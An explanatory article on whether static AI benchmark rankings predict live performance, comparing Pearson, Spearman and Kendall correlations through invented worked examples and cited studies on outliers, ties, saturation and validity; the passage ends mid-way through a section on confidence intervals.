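# Do static benchmark rankings predict live performance? Rank and score correlation as tests of benchmark validity

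## What does it mean for a benchmark to predict live performance?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a shared set of test tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Developers quote benchmark results when they release a model, and people choosing a model expect the one that did best on the test to do best elsewhere too. Researchers usually check this expectation with a correlation. They collect a group of models' results on the benchmark and on some other evaluation, then compute a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the two sets of results agree.

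An insurance company wants a model to answer letters about claims. It has no test of its own, so it picks the model at the top of a leaderboard. That is a good choice if the same model would also be the best at answering the letters, but the company can't tell that from the leaderboard alone.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that people first used benchmarks to decide which computer to buy, and that by 1976 the US government was running standard libraries of mock programs as part of its procurement. Those programs represented jobs the buyer really had, such as file management or word processing. The link between test and job is much looser when the test is a set of exam questions and the job is dealing with a pile of letters. Raji and colleagues object in particular to benchmarks that claim to measure something as broad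 as "language understanding" with whatever tasks their makers had available.

### The basic data

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, given to every model in the same form. A well-known example is MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. In a live evaluation, the tasks or the outcomes arise while the models are running. LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, is live because users type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Contests in which models trade shares or forecast next month's news are also live. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses the word "benchmark" more broadly, to include tests with people in the loop.

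The evaluation against which somebody checks a benchmark is the reference, or criterion. Any evaluation can play that part, including a second static benchmark.

The data for such a check fit in a table with one row per model and one column per evaluation. Here is an invented example with three models, one static benchmark and three possible references, all scored out of 100.

| Model | Static benchmark | Reference with every score 20 points lower | Reference with different spacing | Reference with the top two swapped |
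|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A correlation between benchmark scores and live performance has one data point per model. If a benchmark has 14,000 questions but only three models are compared, the correlation has three data points.

### Order, gaps and level

People who say a benchmark "transfers" may mean that the models keep the same order, that the gaps between their scores stay in proportion, or that the scores themselves stay the same.

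Suppose every model scores 20 points lower on the insurer's letters than on the benchmark. The order of A, B and C stays the same, as do the gaps of 10 and 20 points between them, so Spearman's correlation (which compares ranks) and Pearson's (which compares scores) both equal 1. The company can still use the leaderboard to pick the best of the three models. But if it has decided to drop human checking for any model that gets 85% of letters right, it would stop checking A because of its benchmark score of 90, even though A gets only 70% of the insurer's letters right. Neither correlation would reveal this problem.

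A change in the gaps between scores can also mislead a company looking for value for money, even when the ranking stays the same. On the benchmark, B trails A by 10 points and leads C by 20, so a company might reasonably buy B as a cheaper model that is nearly as good as A. On the letters, B trails A by 25 points and is hardly better than C. The Spearman correlation is still 1 because the order is unchanged, but the company was wrong about B's value for money. If the top two models swap places instead, the average score stays the same, but the company that bought A has the second-best model.

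The three claims differ in strength. If every model keeps its score, the gaps between models and their order also stay the same. If the gaps only stay in proportion, the order still holds. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. A rank correlation tests the weakest claim, that the order stays the same.

Rank agreement and score agreement can also differ in real results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents, AI systems that plan and call software tools, for industrial maintenance. The organisers scored entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden tasks. On the planning track, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the order largely held even though the average score fell by 11.3 points. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many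 were tied. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across just 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with either a fair amount of agreement or a largely reversed ranking.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found nearly the reverse. They gave seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identical benchmark questions through both the programming interface (API) that developers use and the chat window that ordinary customers see. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average only 3.4 points lower in the chat window. The rankings changed far more, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.52 between the two interfaces. On WinoGrande, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower in the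 chat window (88.3% to 89.0%).

The correlations differed largely because the systems' scores were much closer together on some benchmarks than on others. On MMLU, all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the correlation was 0.96. A three-point shift can reorder models that are one point apart but not models that are twenty points apart. Seven systems is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each company runs the same version of a model behind both routes, so some of the gap may come from different models. That hardly matters to a customer of the chat product, because the published score doesn't describe the product they use in either case.

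Earlier experience with image-recognition models suggested that rankings were more dependable than scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the models' rankings carried over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, even to a set of noisy web images that researchers had built to be as unlike the original as possible. Accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. The essay warns against expecting rankings of language models to carry over in the same way. Developers train these models on different and mostly undisclosed parts of the internet, so one model's training data may include far more material resembling the test than another's, which can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

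### How far the new evaluation is from the old one

Of the new evaluations a benchmark might predict, the closest is a fresh sample of the same task, with new questions written in the same way about the same subjects. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the performance on all similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. When NIST analysed 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model is better at the test's questions, but there is no good evidence that it would be better at new ones.

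A different test of the same ability is further from the original benchmark. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of whether a model that excels at International Mathematical Olympiad problems can also solve textbook linear algebra problems in a different format. In industrial maintenance, Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents on tasks about chillers and checking whether the ranking holds for hydraulic pumps. It may not hold. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which covers 61 models and 24 benchmarks, reports contradictory rankings even from benchmarks meant to test similar skills.

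When people use a model, they choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. They ask vague questions, follow up on poor answers, and may prefer a reply for its tone. They also use the model through a product, such as a chat window. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions through the chat window and the API and got different rankings, though different model versions may explain part of the difference.

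Acting in a changing environment is the kind of live performance furthest from a static benchmark. A trading model's profit depends on its decisions, on what other traders do and on which events occur that month. A forecaster can give sensible probabilities and still score badly because of one election. Some of the difference between two models' results is therefore luck that would not repeat in another month. Luck usually matters less on a test with thousands of fixed questions.

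The idea of arranging comparisons by distance goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), which puts reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is the agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Giving a model the same exam twice is at the reliability end, while comparing the exam with a year of customer letters is well towards the validity end.

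What a correlation shows therefore depends on what the ranking is tested against. A correlation of 0.9 with the ranking on a fresh draw of questions is reassuring but shows little about letters, whereas 0.9 against the letters themselves would be remarkable. A low correlation, however, is more damaging when the new questions come from the same benchmark. Patel and colleagues treat a ranking that breaks down on held-out tasks from the same benchmark as badly discredited. A ranking that fails to predict trading profits may still be a good ranking of some other ability, or the profits may be mostly noise.

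### Kinds of validity

The vocabulary for these checks comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the procedure that AI researchers now follow, which is to give the test, independently measure whatever one wants to predict in the same subjects, and correlate the two. If the second measure is taken later, the researcher is studying predictive validity. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. By this standard, it does not matter to the insurer that exam questions look nothing like letters, as long as exam scores predict success with letters. Researchers have to check this case by case. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), for instance, tested commonsense benchmarks against tasks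 that depend on understanding what people mean, and found that they predicted performance on those tasks unevenly.

Construct validity concerns the claim that a test measures some underlying trait, such as anxiety or reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation and the conditions of the study are enough to describe how well the test predicts sweating. But the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs support from a pattern of results, because other explanations are possible, such as academic ambition. For example, the test should also agree with other people's ratings of tenseness and have little to do with career aims.

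Constructs matter to practical buyers as well as to theorists. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation, and must then rely on what is known about the general trait. Similarly, nobody has correlated the leaderboard with the insurer's letters, so the insurer is assuming that the test measures some ability that the letters also require.

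Campbell and Fiske proposed two conditions for a valid test. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept correlate with each other, even when they use different methods. Discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts correlate less. The second condition is easy to overlook because a high correlation looks like evidence of validity. Their classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a part of an ordinary mental-alertness test that used a similar kind of task, so there was little sign of a separate social ability. Similarly, if a coding benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with other coding benchmarks, those correlations don't show that it measures coding.

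None of these checks is better than its reference, and the reference can be poor. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a psychiatrist's rating may be no more valid than the test it is used to judge. They also point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted them over the feeling. But Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that hardly any AI benchmark has passed a test of construct validity, so a new one that agrees with an old one may only share its faults. Votes and profits are closer to what a buyer wants, but they are also measurements and need the same scrutiny.

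### How often benchmark makers check

Most benchmark makers leave much of this validation to others. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. The benchmark was compared with others of its kind in 35.2% of the articles, and with a more realistic setting, the comparison the insurer would most like to see, in only 31.2%. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

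These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. Still, these limitations are too small to account for the weakness in statistics, since only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether a second run would rank the models in the same order.

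## How do Spearman and Pearson correlations work, and why can they disagree?

Suppose n models each have a score x on a static benchmark and a score y on a live evaluation. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Researchers sometimes also use Kendall's, which depends only on which model in each pair scored higher on each evaluation. The three correlations are often similar, but on the same data one can indicate near-perfect agreement while another indicates almost none.

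### The three formulas

To compute Pearson's correlation, r, take each model's distance above or below the average static score (x − x̄) and its distance above or below the average live score (y − ȳ), and multiply the two. The product is positive if the model is above average on both or below average on both. Then add up the products and divide by a term that reflects how spread out the scores are, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

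r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The sign Σ means "add up over all the models". If r is 1, the points on a plot of live scores against static scores lie on a rising straight line.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores. Models that tie share the average of the ranks they would have filled. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give the example of two equal lowest scores, which both get rank 1.5. If there are no ties, the formula shrinks to

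ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With ties this shortcut is no longer exact, and the safe method is to put the averaged ranks into Pearson's formula.

Kendall's correlation, τ, is a count of pairs. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both evaluations put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

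τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Without ties, every pair counts toward either C or D, so the share of pairs ordered alike is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.6 means the two evaluations order 80% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0 means they do so for half, as expected by chance. This makes τ the easiest of the three to explain to someone choosing between two models.

Ties complicate the count. *Statistical dependence* (2018) notes that a tied pair neither agrees nor disagrees, and that there are several rules for handling it. Suppose four models score 70, 80, 80 and 90 on the benchmark and 50, 60, 65 and 70 live. Five of the six pairs agree and the sixth is tied on the benchmark, so the formula above gives 5/6, or 0.83. A variant called τ-b, the default in much statistical software, divides instead by the square root of (pairs not tied on the benchmark) × (pairs not tied live), here √(5 × 6), and gives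 0.91. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops tied pairs and gives 1. The conversion to a share of pairs also fails here, because (1 + 0.83)/2 is 92%, while the benchmark and live results order only 83% of the pairs alike. Anyone who reports a Kendall correlation for scores with many ties should say which version it is.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) show in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations can all be calculated in the same way. For every pair of models, multiply the difference between them on one evaluation by the difference on the other, add up the products, and scale the total to lie between −1 and 1. Using differences in score gives Pearson's r, and using differences in rank gives Spearman's ρ. Using only the sign of each difference (+1, −1, or 0 for a tie) gives Kendall's τ-b. A pair of models 60 points apart on both evaluations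 therefore counts 3,600 times as much in Pearson's correlation as a pair one point apart on both, while the two pairs count equally in Kendall's. Most disagreements between r and ρ arise because they weight pairs differently.

### Changes that leave each correlation the same

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the models follow a straight line, whether the line is steep or nearly flat. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, therefore doesn't change r. The invented example in the previous section showed the effect of a constant, with every live score 20 points lower. Rescaling can mislead a buyer just as badly. Suppose each model's live score is 50 plus a tenth of its static score. Then models that score 40 and 90 on the benchmark score 54 and 59 live. All the models lie on a straight line, so r is 1, but a customer who pays extra for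 the better model gets a lead of 5 points instead of 50.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ stay the same under far more changes to the scores than Pearson's correlation does. *On Correlation Coefficients* (2024) points out that any increasing transformation of the scores leaves both unchanged. For example, squaring positive live scores, taking their logarithms or stretching the top end tenfold would change neither ρ nor τ. As a result, neither contains any information about the size of the gaps between scores.

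Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ can also disagree, because ρ is calculated from squared rank differences, so one large move lowers it heavily. If the last of six models on the benchmark comes first in the live evaluation and the others keep their order, only 5 of the 15 pairs are reversed, so τ is 0.33, but ρ is 0.14. In Example B below, 6 pairs are reversed, so τ is lower, at 0.20, but ρ is higher, at 0.26.

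### Example A: perfect order, uneven gaps

Six hypothetical models have evenly spaced static benchmark scores that average 65. Their live scores average 38.7 and rise slowly at first, then steeply, as the static scores increase.

| Model | Static score | Live score | Static minus average | Live minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 20 | −25 | −18.7 | 466.7 |
| A2 | 50 | 22 | −15 | −16.7 | 250.0 |
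| A3 | 60 | 25 | −5 | −13.7 | 68.3 |
| A4 | 70 | 30 | 5 | −8.7 | −43.3 |
| A5 | 80 | 45 | 15 | 6.3 | 95.0 |
| A6 | 90 | 90 | 25 | 51.3 | 1,283.3 |

The products add up to 2,120. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,750 for the static scores and 3,563.3 for the live scores. So r = 2,120 / √(1,750 × 3,563.3) = 2,120 / 2,497 = 0.85.

Every model has the same rank on both evaluations, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1.00. All 15 pairs agree, so τ is 1.00 too.

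The benchmark ranks these models in the same order as their live scores, and Pearson's r is below 1 only because the relationship is curved. Ten extra points on the benchmark correspond to 2 extra live points at the bottom of the table and 45 at the top. The best-fitting straight line predicts a live score of 69 for A6, which scored 90, and 45 for A4, which scored 30. These errors matter for forecasting live scores with a line, but not for picking the best model.

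Taking logarithms of the live scores straightens the curve somewhat and raises r to 0.93, while ρ stays at 1. A curve can lower r more than in this example. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical article on whether cheap tests can replace an expensive one, shows a set of points that rise without exception but have an r of only 0.78.

Curves like this are likely when a benchmark tests single steps and the live job strings many steps together. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, errors are independent, and the model can't correct them. A model that gets 90% of steps right will finish the job 35% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will finish it 90% of the time, so a 9-point gap on the benchmark becomes a 55-point gap on the job. The research group Epoch AI uses Spearman correlations to compare benchmarks because it expects the relations between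 them to be curved.

### Example B: one weak model and five close ones

In another set of six invented models, one is far behind and the other five are within four points of each other on both evaluations. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Static score | Live score | Static rank | Live rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 80 | 64 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B3 | 81 | 62 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
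| B4 | 82 | 65 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B5 | 83 | 61 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| B6 | 84 | 63 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The average scores are 71.7 and 54.2. The products of the paired distances from these averages add up to 2,735.3, and the squared distances add up to 3,213.3 for the static scores and 2,350.8 for the live scores. So r = 2,735.3 / √(3,213.3 × 2,350.8) = 0.995, which looks like almost perfect agreement.

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35) = 0.26. The two evaluations order 9 of the 15 pairs (60%) the same way and 6 the opposite way, so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20.

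In the pairwise calculation, the products for the five pairs that include B1 add up to 16,427. For instance, B1 and B2 are 60 points apart on the benchmark and 54 apart live, which contributes 3,240. The products for the ten pairs among the other five models add up to −15. Almost all of the 0.995 correlation therefore reflects the fact that B1 is worse than the other models, which is already clear from the scores.

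Without B1, r and ρ are both −0.30, because the remaining scores are one point apart and converting them to ranks doesn't change the correlation. B6, which scores highest of the five on the benchmark, is third in the live evaluation, and B2, which scores lowest, is second. The benchmark would not help a customer choose among these five good models, whatever the correlation across all six.

Using ranks only partly limited B1's effect, since adding B1 still raised ρ from −0.30 to 0.26. B1 is last on both evaluations, so it adds five pairs whose order agrees, raising the number of agreeing pairs from 4 out of 10 to 9 out of 15.

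### What happened in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered both halves of Example B years before chatbots had leaderboards. They wanted to know whether automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations without human help, agreed with human ratings of translation systems. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts how many of a translation's words and phrases also occur in a human translation. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), the field's annual Conference on Machine Translation at first judged metrics by their Spearman correlation with the human ratings. However, many systems were nearly equal in quality, and a metric that put them in a different order from the human ratings could get a much lower Spearman correlation. In 2014 the organisers switched to Pearson correlation.

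That dealt with the near-ties, but it made the results sensitive to outliers, which are systems much better or worse than the rest. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 competition, in which 22 systems translated from English into German. A metric called YiSi-2, which compares each translation with the original sentence, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. When they removed two outlying systems, the correlation fell to −0.01, so the metric's scores had almost no linear relation to the human ratings of the other 20.

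With the outliers removed, BLEU's correlation on the same task fell from 0.97 to 0.81. YiSi-1, a stronger metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so the outliers had also obscured a difference in quality between the metrics. For translation from English into Kazakh, BLEU fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Mathur and colleagues also repeatedly drew ten of the English–German systems at random. Whenever the draw included the worst system, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97.

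An outlier can also pull a correlation down. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and its correlation with the human ratings was −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

Mathur and colleagues propose finding outliers with a rule based on the median, because outliers distort an average. They subtract the median human rating from each system's rating and divide the difference by 1.483 times the median distance from that median. A system is an outlier if the result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In Example B, the median live score is 62.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5. B1 is the only outlier, at −23.6, and every other model is within about 1.1 of zero.

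The rule also flags A6 in Example A, at 6.5. But A6 is the best model on both evaluations and the one a buyer would most want to know about, so dropping it would be a mistake. Mathur and colleagues likewise warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because a large error on an outlier is still a real error in the metric. A report should give the correlation both with and without outliers and say which models account for the difference.

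In a larger sample, a single outlier has much less effect on Spearman's correlation. De Winter and colleagues took a sample of 200 points with a Pearson correlation of 0.23 and a Spearman correlation of 0.22, then added one point, trying thousands of different positions for it. Pearson's correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, and Spearman's from 0.20 to 0.23. Most comparisons of AI models have far fewer than 200 data points, though, and in Example B a single model is a sixth of the data.

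Ranks also don't help when the outliers come as a group. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* starts from 100 observations of two unrelated quantities. Adding one distant outlier inflates Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's, while adding 100 inflates both. For AI models, the group might be an older generation. Suppose a comparison has five old models and five new ones, every new model beats every old one on both evaluations, and the order within each generation is random. ρ will still be about 0.76 on average. Here r and ρ may agree closely and both make the benchmark look more useful than it is for choosing among the new models.

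### Close scores, saturation and ties

Differences between near-equal models hardly affect Pearson's r, because the products of small differences are small. But swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's ρ by the same amount whether they are 0.1 points apart or 30, and when models are very close, such swaps are often due to chance.

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example of the two correlations disagreeing. It compared language models' scores on tasks about data structures, the ways in which programs organise information, with their scores on TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables. Six models had results on both. For tasks about one structure, the skip list, Pearson's r was 0.92 but Spearman's ρ was 0.49, and the two tests ranked only 67% of model pairs in the same order. For tasks about another, the trie, r was slightly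 lower at 0.89, but ρ was 0.94 and the tests agreed on 93% of pairs. The skip-list tasks are therefore a marginally better guide to TableBench than the trie tasks by Pearson's correlation, but a far worse one by Spearman's.

Spearman's ρ is sometimes higher than Pearson's r. He and colleagues report an r of 0.83 and a ρ of 0.90 between their full benchmark and SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, also with six models. *DataSciBench* (2025), a benchmark for data-science agents, reports the more common pattern of a higher r, with an r of 0.85 and a ρ of 0.67 against the coding test LiveCodeBench. It presents the correlation as validation of its method, a claim that the r supports better than the ρ does.

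Saturation both curves the relationship between benchmark and live scores and bunches the top benchmark scores together. Once the best models approach the maximum, their benchmark scores can hardly rise even if their live performance keeps improving. Suppose six models score 50, 70, 90, 97, 98 and 98 on a benchmark and 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95 live. The curve lowers Pearson's r to 0.90, but Spearman's ρ is 0.99 because the two rankings differ only by one tie.

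Suppose the fourth model gains one point on the benchmark and the sixth loses one, a change that might come from a few questions on a rerun. The static scores become 50, 70, 90, 98, 98 and 97. Pearson's correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, while Spearman's falls from 0.99 to 0.81. So on a saturated benchmark, ρ may be higher or lower than r because of a few nearly meaningless differences among the top models.

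Exact ties, the extreme case, become common when a benchmark has few questions or reports rounded scores, as in the industrial-maintenance competition where 20 teams had only eight different public scores. If the live evaluation separates models that tie on the benchmark, a buyer could not have used the benchmark to choose between them, and ρ cannot reach 1 even if the benchmark never puts a pair in the wrong order.

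### Elo ratings and percentages

Static benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers. LMArena turns its users' votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale in chess, where the difference between two ratings corresponds to a probability of winning. Leaving draws aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Because percentages stop at 100 and ratings have no maximum, the relationship between them can't be linear over a wide range.

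The choice of scale alone can change r. Six models rated 1000, 1100, 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500 should win 50%, 64%, 76%, 85%, 91% and 95% of votes against an opponent rated 1000. The ratings and win rates describe the same performance, but the Pearson correlation between them is 0.98 instead of 1. A benchmark's Pearson correlation with LMArena's ratings could therefore differ from its Pearson correlation with win rates from the same votes. Its Spearman correlation would be the same with either.

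A loss of 0.02 is too small for the scale to be the main reason for a low correlation over this range, but the scale does make small differences between Pearson correlations hard to interpret. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, reports an r of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 0.71 with ratings from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The gap may mean that simulating people has more in common with answering exam questions than with pleasing users. Part of it may also come from a curved relationship, an outlier or a different set of models, since each comparison includes only models with available external results. Also reporting Spearman correlations would at least have ruled out the choice of scale as an explanation.

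### A reversal in practice: Project MPG

The choice of correlation can decide which of two benchmarks looks better. In *Project MPG*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024) built a cheap general-purpose score for language models by combining results from a few existing benchmarks. They compared how well this score and MMLU, which has about ten times as many questions, correlated with Chatbot Arena.

| Comparison with Chatbot Arena | Correlation of scores (Pearson) | Correlation of ranks (Spearman) |
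|---|---|---|
| MPG | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.85 |

MPG's scores correlate more strongly with Arena scores than MMLU's do, but its rankings correlate less strongly with Arena rankings. MMLU therefore matches the Arena's order more closely in Spangher and colleagues' table. They emphasise the score correlation, however, and conclude that MPG may be the better tool for quickly estimating a new model's Arena ranking.

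Examples A and B suggest possible explanations. Many of the models had overlapping error margins on MPG. If MPG separates strong models from weak ones but misorders models of similar strength, it will have a high r and a lower ρ, as in Example B. MMLU's pattern would fit a curved relation with fewer models out of order, as in Example A, perhaps because the best models were already bunched near the top of its range. These are guesses, since the cause can't be determined from the correlations alone.

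The reversal may also be partly chance. The published rank correlations and p-values are consistent with 13 models for MPG and 12 for MMLU, so the two rows probably don't cover the same models, and with so few models, one or two swaps in rank can change the correlation considerably. The table doesn't show whether MPG or MMLU is better, but a paper could have reported either conclusion by printing only one of the two columns.

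### Why 0.8 does not always mean the same thing

Researchers often call agreement "high" if a correlation exceeds some threshold. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, point to Liu and colleagues (2021), who used 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, and to Sun and colleagues (2023), who used 0.7 and only rank correlations. To see what difference the measure makes, Perlitz and colleagues computed Kendall and Pearson correlations for many pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a collection of more than 40, and for varying sets of models. A straight line summarised the relation between the two measures fairly well:

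Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21

The line accounted for 85% of the variation. It predicts an r of 0.73 when τ is 0.6 and 0.90 when τ is 0.8. A pair of benchmarks with a τ of 0.7 would typically have an r of about 0.81, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 on r but fail it on τ, even though the models and their scores are the same.

Most of this gap comes from how the correlations are defined. De Winter and colleagues set out exact formulas for converting Pearson's r into Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ when two sets of scores jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution: ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2) and τ = (2/π) arcsin(r). The formulas give the following equivalents for a very large sample.

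| Pearson r | Spearman ρ | Kendall τ | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

A τ of 0.8 is thus a much stricter requirement than an r of 0.8, because it means that nine pairs out of ten agree, while an r of 0.8 corresponds to about eight. In such well-behaved data, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations never differ by more than 0.02. The gap of about 0.2 that Perlitz and colleagues found therefore applies to Kendall's correlation and does not justify adding 0.2 to a Spearman figure. When r and ρ are far apart, as with MPG, the scores have an unusual feature, such as a curve, an outlier or a cluster.

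The fitted line also converts individual results poorly. For Example B, which has a τ of 0.20, it predicts an r of 0.38, but the actual r is 0.995. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a benchmark's agreement with a reference to that of other benchmarks, on the same measure, instead of using fixed thresholds.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of correlation should depend on how the benchmark will be used. An insurer that wants to know whether the higher-ranked of two models will also be better at its letters needs Kendall's correlation, preferably converted into the share of pairs ranked in the same order. Spearman's measures much the same thing on a more familiar scale and gives extra weight to models whose rank changes a lot. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the table, so both can be high even when the wrong model is in first place, and neither measures how serious that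 mistake would be.

If the insurer wants to know how much better an expensive model will be, Pearson's correlation is more relevant than Spearman's, which only compares the order of the models. It should be reported with the slope of the fitted line, since r can be the same whether a ten-point lead on the benchmark corresponds to a lead of ten points or one point in live performance.

None of the three correlations measures the level of performance. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), which examines whether artificial face images can replace photographs of real people in tests, therefore reports the mean absolute error alongside Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. The mean absolute error is the average gap between each model's two scores, ignoring which is higher. In Example B it is 17.5 points, even though r is 0.995. This measure only makes sense when both evaluations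 use the same scale, so it can't compare percentages with Elo ratings.

Which correlation varies less from sample to sample depends on how the scores are distributed. In simulations by de Winter and colleagues with normally distributed scores and a true correlation of 0.8, Spearman's correlation varied up to 18% more than Pearson's. When the scores had heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and the true correlation was 0.4, Pearson's varied 13% to 27% more than Spearman's. They recommend Pearson's for data without outliers and Spearman's otherwise, and consider Spearman's slight loss of precision on well-behaved data worth accepting for its protection against outliers.

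Textbooks often say that Pearson's correlation is for straight-line relations and Spearman's is for any steady rise. This rule is adequate for describing what a given coefficient means, but *Myths about linear and monotonic associations* shows that it fails when the aim is to test whether two quantities are related at all. Pearson's correlation is the better test for some curved relations, and rank correlations are better for some straight ones. Most benchmark comparisons aim to do more than detect a relation, since hardly anybody doubts that two tests of language models are related somehow.

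Reporting both r and ρ takes little extra work once the scores are in a table, and a large difference between them is a useful warning. Similar values are less informative. In Example B, r and ρ are identical once the weak model is removed, because the remaining scores are evenly spaced. When the models come from two generations, both correlations can be high merely because of the gap between the generations.

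A scatter plot with one labelled dot per model makes most of these problems easy to see. Example A would appear as a curve that climbs steeply at the end, and Example B as a tight cluster with one dot far away in the corner. Mathur and colleagues consider such plots the best way to judge a metric, because very different patterns can have the same correlation. Spangher and colleagues include a plot of MPG against Chatbot Arena but not one of MMLU against Chatbot Arena, so readers can't check whether a curve or a single odd model accounts for MMLU's lower Pearson correlation.

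## How far can a correlation computed from a few models be trusted?

Suppose the insurer has ten models answer its letters and finds a correlation of 0.8 between their performance and their benchmark scores. Ten other models might have given 0.5 or 0.9. The 0.8 is an estimate of the "true" correlation, the one an unlimited supply of comparable models would give. With few models, the estimate can be far off by chance. Noisy scores or very similar models can also make it too low, and adding more models of the same kind, tested in the same way, won't fix that.

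### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For Pearson's correlation, the usual formula is one that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in the 1920s:

tanh(atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

Here n is the number of models. The function atanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] stretches the scale near 1, where a correlation can fall much further than it can rise. This makes the error about the same size in both directions, and tanh then converts the two ends of the interval back into correlations.

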